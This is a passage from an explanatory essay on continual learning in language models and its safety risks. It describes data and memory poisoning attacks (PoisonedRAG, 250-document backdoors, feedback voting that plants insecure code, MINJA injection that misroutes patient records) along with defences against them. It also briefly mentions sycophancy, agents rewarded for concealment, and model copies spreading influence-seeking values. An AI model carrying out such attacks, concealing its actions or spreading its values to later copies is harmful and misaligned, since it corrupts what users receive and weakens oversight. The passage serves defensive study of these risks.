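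Byrnes's argument concerns models with frozen weights, so it does not rule out ordinary transformers that developers keep retraining. He expects a working solution to include explicit steps that change the weights, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method that generates an adapter from a document almost instantly, Byrnes replied that it was not continual learning in his sense. He therefore disagrees with the extension thesis mainly about what such models would be able to do.

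### Eight update methods compared

Harrington and colleagues put changes to text and changes to weights through the same tests in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. Their main model was the small open model Qwen3-8B, used without its step-by-step reasoning mode. They compared four pairs of methods:

- GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits a running file of advice.
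- SFT and SDFT train the weights on examples. SDFT also pulls the model towards its own behaviour before the current stage.
- GRPO and SDPO train the weights on the model's own scored attempts.
- Cartridges and In-place TTT compress material into small trainable parts or temporary weight changes.

Each method goes through a series of stages and updates the system after each one. If R with subscripts i and j is the accuracy on task j after stage i, and there are K stages, the loss of earlier abilities is

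BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (R_K,k − R_k,k), summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

BWT stands for backward transfer. Suppose a system learns three tasks. Its accuracy on the first falls from 60% just after training to 55% at the end, and on the second from 70% to 40%. Its backward transfer is the average change, (−5 − 30)/2 = −17.5 percentage points. A similar measure, forward transfer, compares accuracy on a task just before the system trains on it with accuracy at the start. It is positive when earlier tasks have prepared the system for later ones.

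SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting accuracy on all three unrelated tasks (using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions). ACE was slightly more stable than GEPA, but it also lost accuracy on the financial questions once the biology task began.

The methods ranked differently when facts changed over time. Harrington and colleagues took four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained the model on 500 changed facts per interval, and tested it on changed and unchanged facts. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some new facts without that loss.

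An appendix weakens this result by showing that many of the "changed facts" were only edits to formatting or list order. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the new ones. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22, with SDPO starting from 0.17. Noisy data therefore caused most of the trade-off between new and old facts, but the new facts were still hard to learn.

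In a third test, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual filing. It trained on filings from 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from around 50%, the level of guessing, to about 62%, while that of GEPA, ACE and GRPO fell. The 62% is uncertain because each year had only 50 test filings, and only one later year was left by the end of training. If the figure comes from that year alone, it means 31 correct answers out of 50, and guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

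The last test comes closest to an agent at work. The model had to complete chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, ACE's file of advice raised the success rate of a larger, 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised the small model's success rate from zero to 40.0%, though it reached only 6.7% on ten-step chains. The training examples came from a stronger agent rather than from the small model's own experience.

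Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing prompts is not enough in most of these settings. For a model of this size, that supports Byrnes's view that weights matter, although ACE's result in the email test shows that text can store some lessons from experience. Larger models use their context better and might need fewer weight updates. The experiments favour the extension thesis on architecture. SDFT and GRPO, which each performed best in at least one setting, train an unmodified transformer, while Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little from new tasks. However, In-place TTT was at a disadvantage because it discards its update after every input and so could not accumulate what it learned.

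### New ability or wider use of an old one

Knoche argues that much of the ability needed for continual learning already exists. A model's weights hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes. Its context window can hold a 300-page book, and the model can learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples in that window. But it has no way to transfer what it learns in context into its weights. Knoche compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new memories. He calls this an overhang, meaning ability that goes unused because one connection is missing. If someone finds that connection, progress could be sudden.

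This supports only part of the extension thesis. Knoche expects the connection to involve new memory modules, and he writes of "a new learning paradigm". He also suspects that learning in context mostly recombines ideas the model already has, while learning in the weights could form new ones. Forming new ideas would be a new kind of ability, even if developers achieved it by adding a part to an existing model.

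A commenter on Knoche's essay thinks data is the bigger obstacle. Books and PDFs rarely show someone attempting a task, failing, receiving feedback and improving. A model trained on them may have a working memory module and still not know how to learn from experience. If so, models have less unused ability than Knoche supposes, because laboratories would first have to collect or generate expensive new training data.

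In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts how models are trained with how workers learn on the job. AI laboratories pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial spreadsheets, while people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. He recalls a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that anyone could easily train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody would build one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, whereas a human employee learns both from a few comments.

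A reasonable reply is that laboratories can teach common skills once and give them to every copy of a model, which is more efficient than having each copy learn them at work. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but thinks people who make this argument underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

A commenter on Patel's essay gives a stronger reply, which is to think of thousands of copies of a model as a single learner. Each copy might need far more examples than a person, but tens of thousands could gather experience at once, identify a missing skill, build practice environments for it and retrain the shared model, and so learn some jobs faster than a human. The commenter notes that this would not work for tasks that nobody can repeat a thousand times, such as winning a war.

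*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short personal essay, describes a further difficulty with such pooled learning. A company could improve its model's general understanding of programming by retraining it every month on successful coding sessions. The retrained model still would not know the state of a particular project, because that information exists only in the context of the session. Notes can supply some of it. A system that combines retraining for general skills with notes for the current job would still be an extension of present models, though it would depend on choosing the right notes.

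Patel expects gradual progress, as with in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. In December 2025 he predicted that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning the following year, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic and has said the problem might be less difficult than it seems, Transformer reports. If Patel is right about the pace, each release will look like an extension of the last, even if the eventual models can do things that today's cannot.

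### Why an extension can still be dangerous

Continual learning is not necessarily less worrying if it needs no new architecture. The size of an engineering change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The best self-edit in the Illinois experiments, for example, was a tiny change that clearly raised accuracy. An extension can also reach users quickly, because a company can add it to a product that people already use.

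The main safety question is whether the model in use is still the one that was tested. A standard transformer that its developer retrains every night no longer matches the tested version, whereas a completely new architecture would still match if its developer froze it before release. Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) counts reinforcement learning, a common way to shape a finished model's behaviour, among the alignment methods that do not suit a changing model.

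Knoche gives a reason why later learning could weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers teach these refusals in terms of the concepts the model has at the time. If it later learns to classify a request differently, for example as ordinary negotiation rather than deception, it may no longer refuse. His essay offers no experiment to support this hypothesis, but the mechanism would work in an ordinary transformer as well as in a new design.

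The safety claim holds for some tools. A developer can run existing tests on any saved checkpoint of an updated transformer, and a person can read a memory stored as text. But the number of tests needed grows with every update, and also with every user if each user's copy learns separately.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and take comfort in the idea that powerful AI will need a new paradigm. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this says little about when such AI will arrive. It applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that uses the age of something to predict how much longer it will last. In a common form of the rule, the chance of waiting longer than t years is

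a / (a + t),

where a is the present age. The transformer is nine years old. The formula gives a 50% chance of waiting more than nine years for an equally important advance, and a 25% chance that one arrives within three. The rule is crude, and the essay is about artificial general intelligence, not continual learning. Its main point does not depend on the exact figures, because laboratories already have the computing power to scale up a new design soon after someone finds it.

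### Evidence that would decide between the views

The table sets out results that would support or weaken each part of the extension thesis.

| Claim | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: developers do not need a different network | Large standard transformers keep improving for months through notes and retraining, without losing earlier abilities | They stop improving, while modified designs of similar size and cost continue |
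| Ability: continual learning widens existing competence | Systems become better at particular jobs but keep relying on concepts from their original training | Systems develop useful concepts that were absent from that training, and build on them |
| Safety: present methods carry over with changes | Tests on one checkpoint reliably predict the behaviour of later ones, or cheap repeat tests catch the differences | Updated systems pass the same tests but behave differently in use |

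The dispute over context needs a separate test, because a standard transformer might fail to learn from a textbook in its context but succeed after training on it. That result would favour Byrnes on context without refuting the architectural claim. His linear algebra experiment would show the difference, but it requires training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text. A model trained only on old books would allow a cheaper test. Researchers could give it modern textbooks in context, train a second copy on the same textbooks, and compare the two on problems the textbooks do not solve.

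Byrnes's doubt about imitating learners is easier to check. Researchers could train a transformer on records of a game-playing program as it improves, but end the records well before the program reaches its best play. If the frozen transformer then discovered better strategies than any in the records, it would have learned how to learn, not just how to play. If it levelled off near the last recorded performance, that would support Byrnes's doubt.

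## Keeping the learning data trustworthy

A system that learns from its users can quickly learn harmful behavior from them. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Bad data can enter CodeBot's learning stream through the documents it reads, its users' reactions, its stored notes, and text that it or another model has written. The table shows who can add to each source and how far a bad entry spreads.

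| Entry point | Who can write to it | What a corrupted entry changes | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anyone who can publish or edit something the system reads | One answer, or lasting behaviour if the system saves or trains on the content | The person asking, or every user after shared training |
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | The behaviour that the next update strengthens | Every user of the updated model or adapter |
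| Memory store | The system, in response to its users and the documents it reads | The context of later sessions | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
| Model outputs | The system, its copies and other models | The knowledge, habits and traits of later versions | Every user of a model trained on them |

### Documents

A planted document can change the answer an assistant gives when it looks something up, while leaving the assistant itself unaltered. PoisonedRAG, an attack that planted five documents per question, succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats. Deleting the documents ends the problem unless the assistant has already saved the false answer in its memory store or its developer has trained it on that answer.

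People who can edit public web pages can alter the training data of models that learn from the web. The same survey describes a way to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. That is about 40,000 images.

Whether a small share is enough depends on how much poison a model needs. To investigate this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They assumed an attacker who could place a fixed number of documents in the training data and write anything in them. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

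The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. The backdoors they planted in early training did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though they cite other work in which backdoors persisted, especially in larger models. A system that learns after release has already been through that later training, so poison in its learning stream would not have to survive it.

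### User feedback

Users can teach a chatbot false information by voting on its answers, even though they can't write its training documents and can only vote on what the model produces. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attacker who has an ordinary account, writes prompts and gives thumbs up or down. The prompts lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, and the attacker votes for that answer whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, even to people who ask an ordinary question.

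Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and 2,000 items of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned. One set of poisoned votes supported the existence of an imaginary animal, the wag. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For invented financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed in either case, so an update gate that tested only general ability would have let these updates through.

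The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news even when the attacker supplied 40% of the feedback. With a training set of 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained false claims.

Insecure code was the exception, and it is the case closest to CodeBot. The attacker rewarded code that switched off a standard security check on internet connections. With 200 poisoned items, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If they are right, coding assistants are unusually vulnerable, because the code used in their original training contains many bad programming habits.

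The paper says a single user could do this, but in its main experiments that user would have supplied a tenth of all the feedback, which would stand out in any popular product. The researchers also simulated the feedback records instead of collecting them through a live service. A second training method, DPO, gave much smaller effects, with the false option appearing in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The evidence shows that votes can plant facts and habits in small models, but not how easily one person could do this to a commercial assistant.

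Hillel and colleagues did not test signals like those Cursor uses, which an attacker could corrupt by deliberately accepting bad code.

### The memory store

People usually cannot write directly to an agent's memory store, but what they say can lead the agent to save something there. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced one such attack, MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets an agent to save a malicious record during what looks like normal use. The agent later retrieves the record while helping someone else.

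One of its targets was an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. Hospital staff share the agent's memory store, because one person's queries are often useful to another. An attacker plants a record stating that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number, so when a doctor asks about the first patient, the agent returns information about the second. The original study reported that the agents stored the malicious records over 95% of the time, and that on most datasets the attack then succeeded over 70% of the time.

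Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these rates were high partly because the memory stores had been nearly empty. They repeated the health-records attack on an empty store, and it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 53% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate entries already in the store, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

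Correct records seem to have limited the false record's effect in two ways. The agent retrieved only the three stored records most similar to each new question, so correct records about the patient could keep the false one out of the context window. This happened often with GPT-4o-mini. The Llama agent accepted the malicious instruction nearly every time but followed the pattern of the correct examples instead.

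The experiment covered one pair of patients and one question. Its agent judged similarity by counting how many characters differ between two texts, while many memory systems compare meaning through embeddings. A different retrieval method might favour the false record. The result still suggests that a well-stocked store offers protection only if it contains correct entries on the subject under attack, so even a thousand notes about indentation would not protect against a false note about a software library.

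*InjecMEM* (2026) reports that an attacker can steer an agent's later responses towards an output chosen in advance with a single interaction, and that the same planted text works on several models from one family. Most of its experiments used synthetic conversations in a controlled setting.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) cites a report on hacking the memory of Google's Gemini and another on companies manipulating AI memory for profit. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that existing research does not establish how common memory attacks are in deployed systems. They describe the underlying danger as memory becoming "silently authoritative", which happens when an agent stores a passing remark and later treats it as established knowledge.

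*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that agents do better on long tasks when they readily save and retrieve records, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities. If CodeBot saved a note only after a programmer confirmed it, it would be harder to poison, but it would also learn less from corrections that people don't stop to confirm.

### Text written by models

Because CodeBot learns partly from its own earlier output, each update can reinforce its mistakes without anyone intending it.

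A model's uncertainty can be lost when people reuse its output. Suppose CodeBot writes that a setting "probably" improves speed, and a programmer copies the advice into the project's manual without the "probably". When CodeBot later learns from the manual, it treats its own guess as a fact. Kasneci and Kasneci call this uncertainty laundering. They also discuss model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on text from earlier models lose rare information and become more alike. The severity of model collapse depends on whether developers keep a supply of fresh human writing.

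In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits even though the data seems unrelated to them. Someone checking such data for harmful content would have no reason to reject it, so it is important to know which model produced an item as well as what the item contains.

Traits can spread more directly through a shared memory store or a shared update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series on learning agents, treats several coding agents working from one CLAUDE.md file as an early example. It draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values are more likely to spread than others. If a copy of a model develops the aim of gaining long-term influence, it has a reason to pass its values to later copies, unlike a copy that only wants to finish the current task.

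The available evidence for this is indirect. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded people to post text online that helped others bring up the same persona. Those personas needed human help to spread, which agents with a shared memory would not need. However, these cases do not show that a lasting change of values would spread through ordinary working notes.

### Whether a larger stream dilutes poison

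Having far more ordinary users than attackers protects a popular product if the harm depends on the poisoned share of the data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned items.

Suppose 250 poisoned items are enough to plant a backdoor in CodeBot, whatever the size of its learning stream. The table shows what share of one day's data those items would make up. The last column shows how long they would take to arrive if one item in every 100,000 were poisoned.

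| Items per day | 250 items as a share of one day's data | Time for 250 to arrive at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 days |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 25 days |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 2.5 days |

Under this assumption, a hundredfold increase in the stream's size gives no protection. If attackers grow in number along with other users, they reach the threshold a hundred times sooner in the larger product. If an attack instead needed 0.1% of a day's data, the attacker would have to supply 100 items in the smallest stream and 10,000 in the largest.

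Both patterns occur, for different kinds of harm. Souly and colleagues studied a particular behaviour tied to a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured how far random corruption reduces a model's general ability to predict clean text. They found that the loss of quality Δ roughly follows

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage, though by how much depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. Dilution therefore helps against rubbish in the data, but much less against a consistent attempt to teach one thing.

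Hillel and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Examples that support the same false claim all push the weights in the same direction. Ordinary feedback about holiday plans or spreadsheets pushes them in unrelated directions, so it does little to cancel the effect. Consistent with this, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones.

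#### From one long training run to many small updates

Souly and colleagues' main experiment resembles creating a new model, but some of their others are closer to the nightly adjustment of an existing one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

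The researchers also resumed training a half-finished model, Pythia 6.9B, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack worked about equally well with anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned, once the model had seen the same number of poisoned items. It was less efficient when many of those items were in the same batch (the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. If so, frequent small updates could help an attacker, who can spread the items over many adjustments.

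Forgetting works the other way. When the poisoning stopped and the researchers continued with clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened. A simple calculation shows why the speed matters. Suppose each update adds p poisoned items and also erases a fraction f of the effect of earlier ones. The accumulated effect then climbs towards that of

p / f

items. With five poisoned items per update and 2% erased each time, it approaches 250. If each update erased 10%, it would level off at 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in the main experiment. Real forgetting is less regular than this. In one of the Pythia experiments the backdoor faded more and more slowly, which would let old poison last longer than the formula implies.

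*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on very small updates. In the study, four models that learned from each message became more willing to answer a hostile user's harmful requests, and most of the increase disappeared when the models learned from other text instead. The updates lasted only for one conversation, so the study does not show what happens when many users share a model for months.

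These results give good reason not to rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data. But none of the experiments tested reinforcement learning from live use, where the attacker controls rewards and the updates continue indefinitely, so they don't show whether 250 poisoned samples would be safe or dangerous for a system like Composer.

### Feedback that rewards pleasing answers

Honest users can also corrupt the learning signal. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and training on their approval can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this reason.

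Training can create a similar problem in a coding assistant. Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot to fix a failing test. CodeBot could explain that the program's design is wrong, which programmers accept 40% of the time, or patch the code to make the test pass, which they accept 70% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward for Tab, the average score is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, so the explanation scores 0.15 and the patch scores 0.45. Training therefore favours the patch, even when it leaves the fault in place.

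More feedback gives the developer a more precise estimate of what programmers accept, but no better idea of what helps them. For a measured acceptance rate of 70%, the typical error is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 responses and about 0.5 after 10,000.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how work changes people. Employees whose firm rewards billable hours may become less honest about their time, and people who need attention online may drift towards material that is eye-catching rather than true. The essay also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, so the agent was rewarded for concealment as part of learning its job.

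Random errors in the reward also cause problems. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that online reinforcement learning handled changed facts well but was sensitive to noisy rewards. The method that adapts fastest can also learn quickly from bad feedback.

Blocking suspicious accounts doesn't help here, because every item comes from a real user with a real preference. The developer has to change what it rewards. It could wait a month to see whether accepted code still works, or pay experts to judge a sample of answers, but either would make learning slower or more expensive. The essay also proposes a small amount of training on the model's intended character before each release. This would help counteract bad habits from the latest batch, but the developer would still need to know which habits to target.

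### Why single items are harder to screen

A company that offers fine-tuning normally receives the customer's whole dataset before training begins and can filter all of it. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker can give a learning agent the same material one item at a time.

Checking the full set of data before training matters because many poisoned items look harmless alone. One thumbs-up for a statement about wags could be a joke or a mistake. But if 200 items in a set of 2,000 support the same odd claim, a simple search for near-duplicates would reveal the pattern. With the full set, a developer can also group items by account, or train a trial model with and without a suspicious group and compare the two. A system that updates after every message has to decide whether to learn from each one before there is a pattern to find, and the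 attacker can watch how it responds and adjust the next message.

Screening each item separately can also produce mostly false alarms, because poisoned items are rare. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, then in a stream of one million items that includes 250 poisoned ones, it will flag 225 poisoned items and about 10,000 clean ones. Only about 2% of the flagged items are poisoned, so having people check them all would be slow and costly.

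If the developer discards everything the filter flags, 25 poisoned items remain and only 1% of the clean data is lost. But that 1% is likely to include a disproportionate share of the valuable corrections about rare programming languages or new libraries, because filters tend to flag unusual items.

When a system learns in batches, its developer can examine some of the data together before each update. Cursor, for example, gathers a large number of interactions in each five-hour cycle before updating Composer. An attacker could avoid notice by contributing only a few items per cycle. To detect this, the developer would have to keep records across updates and search them together. A memory network that changes while it reads, like the one in Titans, leaves no time to examine a batch of data before learning from it.

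Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, from the original training data. Continual learning also weakens this safeguard. A frozen model can look up the missing information, but it can use only what fits in one context window. A learning agent could study the same material over weeks and retain it. To preserve the safeguard, a filter on the learning stream would have to keep out everything the developer had removed earlier.

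### Defences and their costs

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. A developer can remove suspicious data before training, limit its influence during training, or look for damage afterwards. The second and third require access to the model's internals, and the third also needs a small set of data known to be clean. A company that rents a model may therefore be able to apply only the first. A system that updates every few hours also has to repeat its checks that often.

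#### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where an item came from. For CodeBot, it might include the account, the time, the document the agent was reading, the version of the model that wrote the suggestion, and every update that later used the item. If the developer discovers a hostile account, it can use these records to find everything the account contributed. The developer can also use them to separate human corrections from CodeBot's own words, which helps against the feedback loops described above.

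The records take up storage and contain sensitive information about users. They also become less precise when the system combines items. If CodeBot summarises ten conversations into one note, nobody can tell which conversation a false sentence came from unless the note keeps its links to the originals. Knowing where an item came from also doesn't establish that it is true, since an honest programmer can be wrong and an attacker can take over an honest programmer's account.

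Researchers have begun to build such records for agent memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) cites MemLineage, a system that uses the history of stored entries to control what an agent does with them. It also cites work on the limits of using provenance to detect poisoned memory, which is a reason to treat the records as support for other defences.

#### Quarantine before learning

A developer can quarantine new data, for example for a week, before training on it. In that time, other users may report a planted document, an administrator may close a hostile account, or a pattern may appear that wasn't visible on the first day.

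A week's quarantine means that the system learns a week late. This delay is usually tolerable for a fact about a new software library. It is a bigger problem for Cursor's method of reinforcement learning, which needs reactions to the current model's own behaviour. At one update every five hours, week-old reactions would concern a checkpoint about 34 versions out of date. Cursor would have to slow the cycle or adjust for the difference between the old and new models. Quarantine therefore suits documents and stored notes better than live rewards.

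A more selective version lets the system answer a suspicious user normally but stops it from learning from the exchange. People flagged by mistake still get normal service, and an attacker learns less about what the filter detects. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend suspending lasting updates as one response when risk builds up over a conversation.

#### Caps on one user's influence

If the number of poisoned items matters, a developer can limit how many items each account contributes. With a cap of five, an attacker who needs 250 items in a single update has to control 50 accounts.

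The cap also has to apply over time. Composer's cycle allows almost five updates a day, so a limit of five items per update would still let one account contribute 24 a day and reach 250 in less than 11 days. A limit of five items per month would prevent this, but it would also discard most of the corrections from the product's heaviest users, which may be the best available.

Caps are only as strong as the checks on who opens accounts, because free accounts are easy to create in large numbers. Paid or company accounts cost more to fake. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* recommends strong user authentication for agents with memory, along with memory isolation, which keeps one user's records away from other users. With isolation, a poisoned note affects only the user who caused it, but the system loses the shared learning that made the hospital's common memory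 useful.

#### Filtering incoming and retained data

A filter can check what enters the system or what the system keeps. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a filter on incoming messages flagged every attack before its final request, while a detector for unsafe updates missed every successful attack on the model they tried it on. This favours checking data before the model learns from it. However, those attacks became openly harmful as they went on. A message filter would have less to detect if someone voted for insecure code that looked ordinary.

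When a system learns by writing notes, a developer can check what it retained as well as what it encountered, but learning stored in weights allows no equivalent check. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts the ability to check notes as an advantage of text. For example, a long, innocent-looking conversation might leave a single line in memory that sends one patient's requests to another patient's file, and that line is easier to flag than the conversation.

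Notes can still mislead a reader. MINJA-style records are short and plausible, and the original study found that standard moderation filters did little to stop them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads) only partly protect against memory poisoning.

Sunil and colleagues gave each record a trust score based on signals such as whether its code ran safely and whether it fitted the request. The agent ignored records below a threshold, and scores declined with age. The threshold was hard to set, since a strict one could reject every record and a loose one let subtle attacks through. Lowering scores with age gradually removes both old attacks and correct records, which is a problem when those records still matter, as with a note about a patient's allergy.

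#### Certified bounds

The defences described so far make poisoning harder but guarantee nothing. A certified defence proves that no set of poisoned items below a certain size can change a given answer. One such method, by Levine and Feizi, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers by vote. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* lists it among training-time defences.

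Each poisoned item falls into one part of the data, so it can influence only one model. Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a piece of code is safe, and the result is 700 no and 300 yes. Changing one model's vote narrows the gap of 400 by two, so an attacker needs at least 200 poisoned items to produce a tie. The developer can guarantee the answer against up to 199 poisoned items, whatever they contain.

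To guarantee that 250 poisoned items can't change the winning answer, that answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each model would learn from a small fraction of the data and would probably perform worse as a result. The method also suits questions with a few fixed answers better than requests to write a program, where hundreds of models could give hundreds of different replies.

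If a model keeps learning, the bound has to cover its whole history of updates. If the developer divides each night's data afresh, an attacker who returns every night can eventually get bad data into the training of all the models. Assigning each account permanently to one part would prevent this, and the guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of hostile accounts instead of a certain number of items. CodeBot's developer might be able to use this method for a small classifier that decides which feedback to accept, even if it could never train CodeBot itself 501 times.

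## How new learning damages earlier abilities and safeguards

Clean data can harm a model too. Suppose CodeBot's developer removes every planted document and hostile vote from the learning stream and trains only on honest corrections to Python code. CodeBot may still get worse at database queries, or become more likely to help with malware requests it used to refuse, because the update changed weights that those behaviours also depend on.

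### Why updates overwrite old behaviour

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, weight by weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. If g_new is the gradient for the new examples, g_old the gradient for an older ability and η the size of the step, the older ability's loss changes by about

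−η (g_new · g_old),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a toy model with two weights, let g_new = (3, −1) and g_old = (−1, 2). The product is −3 − 2 = −5, so the step raises the old loss by about 5η. The new examples call for a lower first weight and a higher second one, while the old ability needs the reverse.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only new examples, so it never computes g_old and its updates don't account for damage to earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a collision. They contrast it with isolation, which gives new material its own modules, and fusion, which mixes old and new material during training.

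New learning can damage a model's refusals as easily as any other skill. Developers teach models to refuse using relatively few examples. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, continued training on raw text involves trillions of tokens, while later adjustments to a model's preferences use feedback on thousands of examples. If the model then learns from ordinary coding requests, it gets little practice at refusing.

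The survey also distinguishes forgetting a safeguard from a conflict between a safeguard and new preferences. In the first case, CodeBot might stop warning about insecure code because no recent example included a warning. In the second, if programmers reject suggestions that carry warnings, the learning signal directly opposes the safeguard, and the developer has to decide which should take priority. Most existing methods address only forgetting.

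### Measuring what a model has lost

Backward transfer, the measure that Harrington and colleagues used to compare their eight update methods, sets a model's final score on each earlier task against its score just after learning that task. It leaves out anything the model gained and then lost in between. Suppose CodeBot learns Python, then JavaScript, then database queries:

| Score on | After Python | After JavaScript | After database queries |
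|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| JavaScript | – | 75% | 71% |
| Database queries | – | – | 82% |

The final Python score is 10 points below its level just after training on Python, and the final JavaScript score is 4 points below its level just after training on JavaScript, so backward transfer is (−10 − 4)/2 = −7 points. Chen and colleagues also use a forgetting rate, which averages the falls from the highest score the model reached on each language before the last stage. Training on JavaScript had raised the Python score to 88%, so the falls are 18 and 4 points and the forgetting rate is 11 points.

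Either average can hide a lost safeguard. If an update raises a model's Python score by 20 points and lowers its refusal rate on malware requests by 20, backward transfer averaged over the two is zero. A developer who cares about refusals therefore needs to track them separately.

Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model, using two sets of language tasks, each in two orders. Training a single adapter on every task in turn gave an average forgetting rate of 40.1 points and a final score of 26.2. O-LoRA, which confines each task's adapter to directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters, cut forgetting to 9.1 points and raised the final score to 47.9. LFPT5, which learns separate prompts for different tasks, had the best final score, 50.7, but forgot more than O-LoRA.

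The single adapter's results depended heavily on task order. On one benchmark, its final score was 34.5 with one order and 55.8 with the other, while O-LoRA's scores differed by less than two points. This consistency is an advantage in a released product, where users decide which tasks come next. According to the survey, larger models may behave differently.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

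In an early paper on the safety problem, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to produce harmful answers. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting and test whether remedies for forgetting also preserve the model's refusals.

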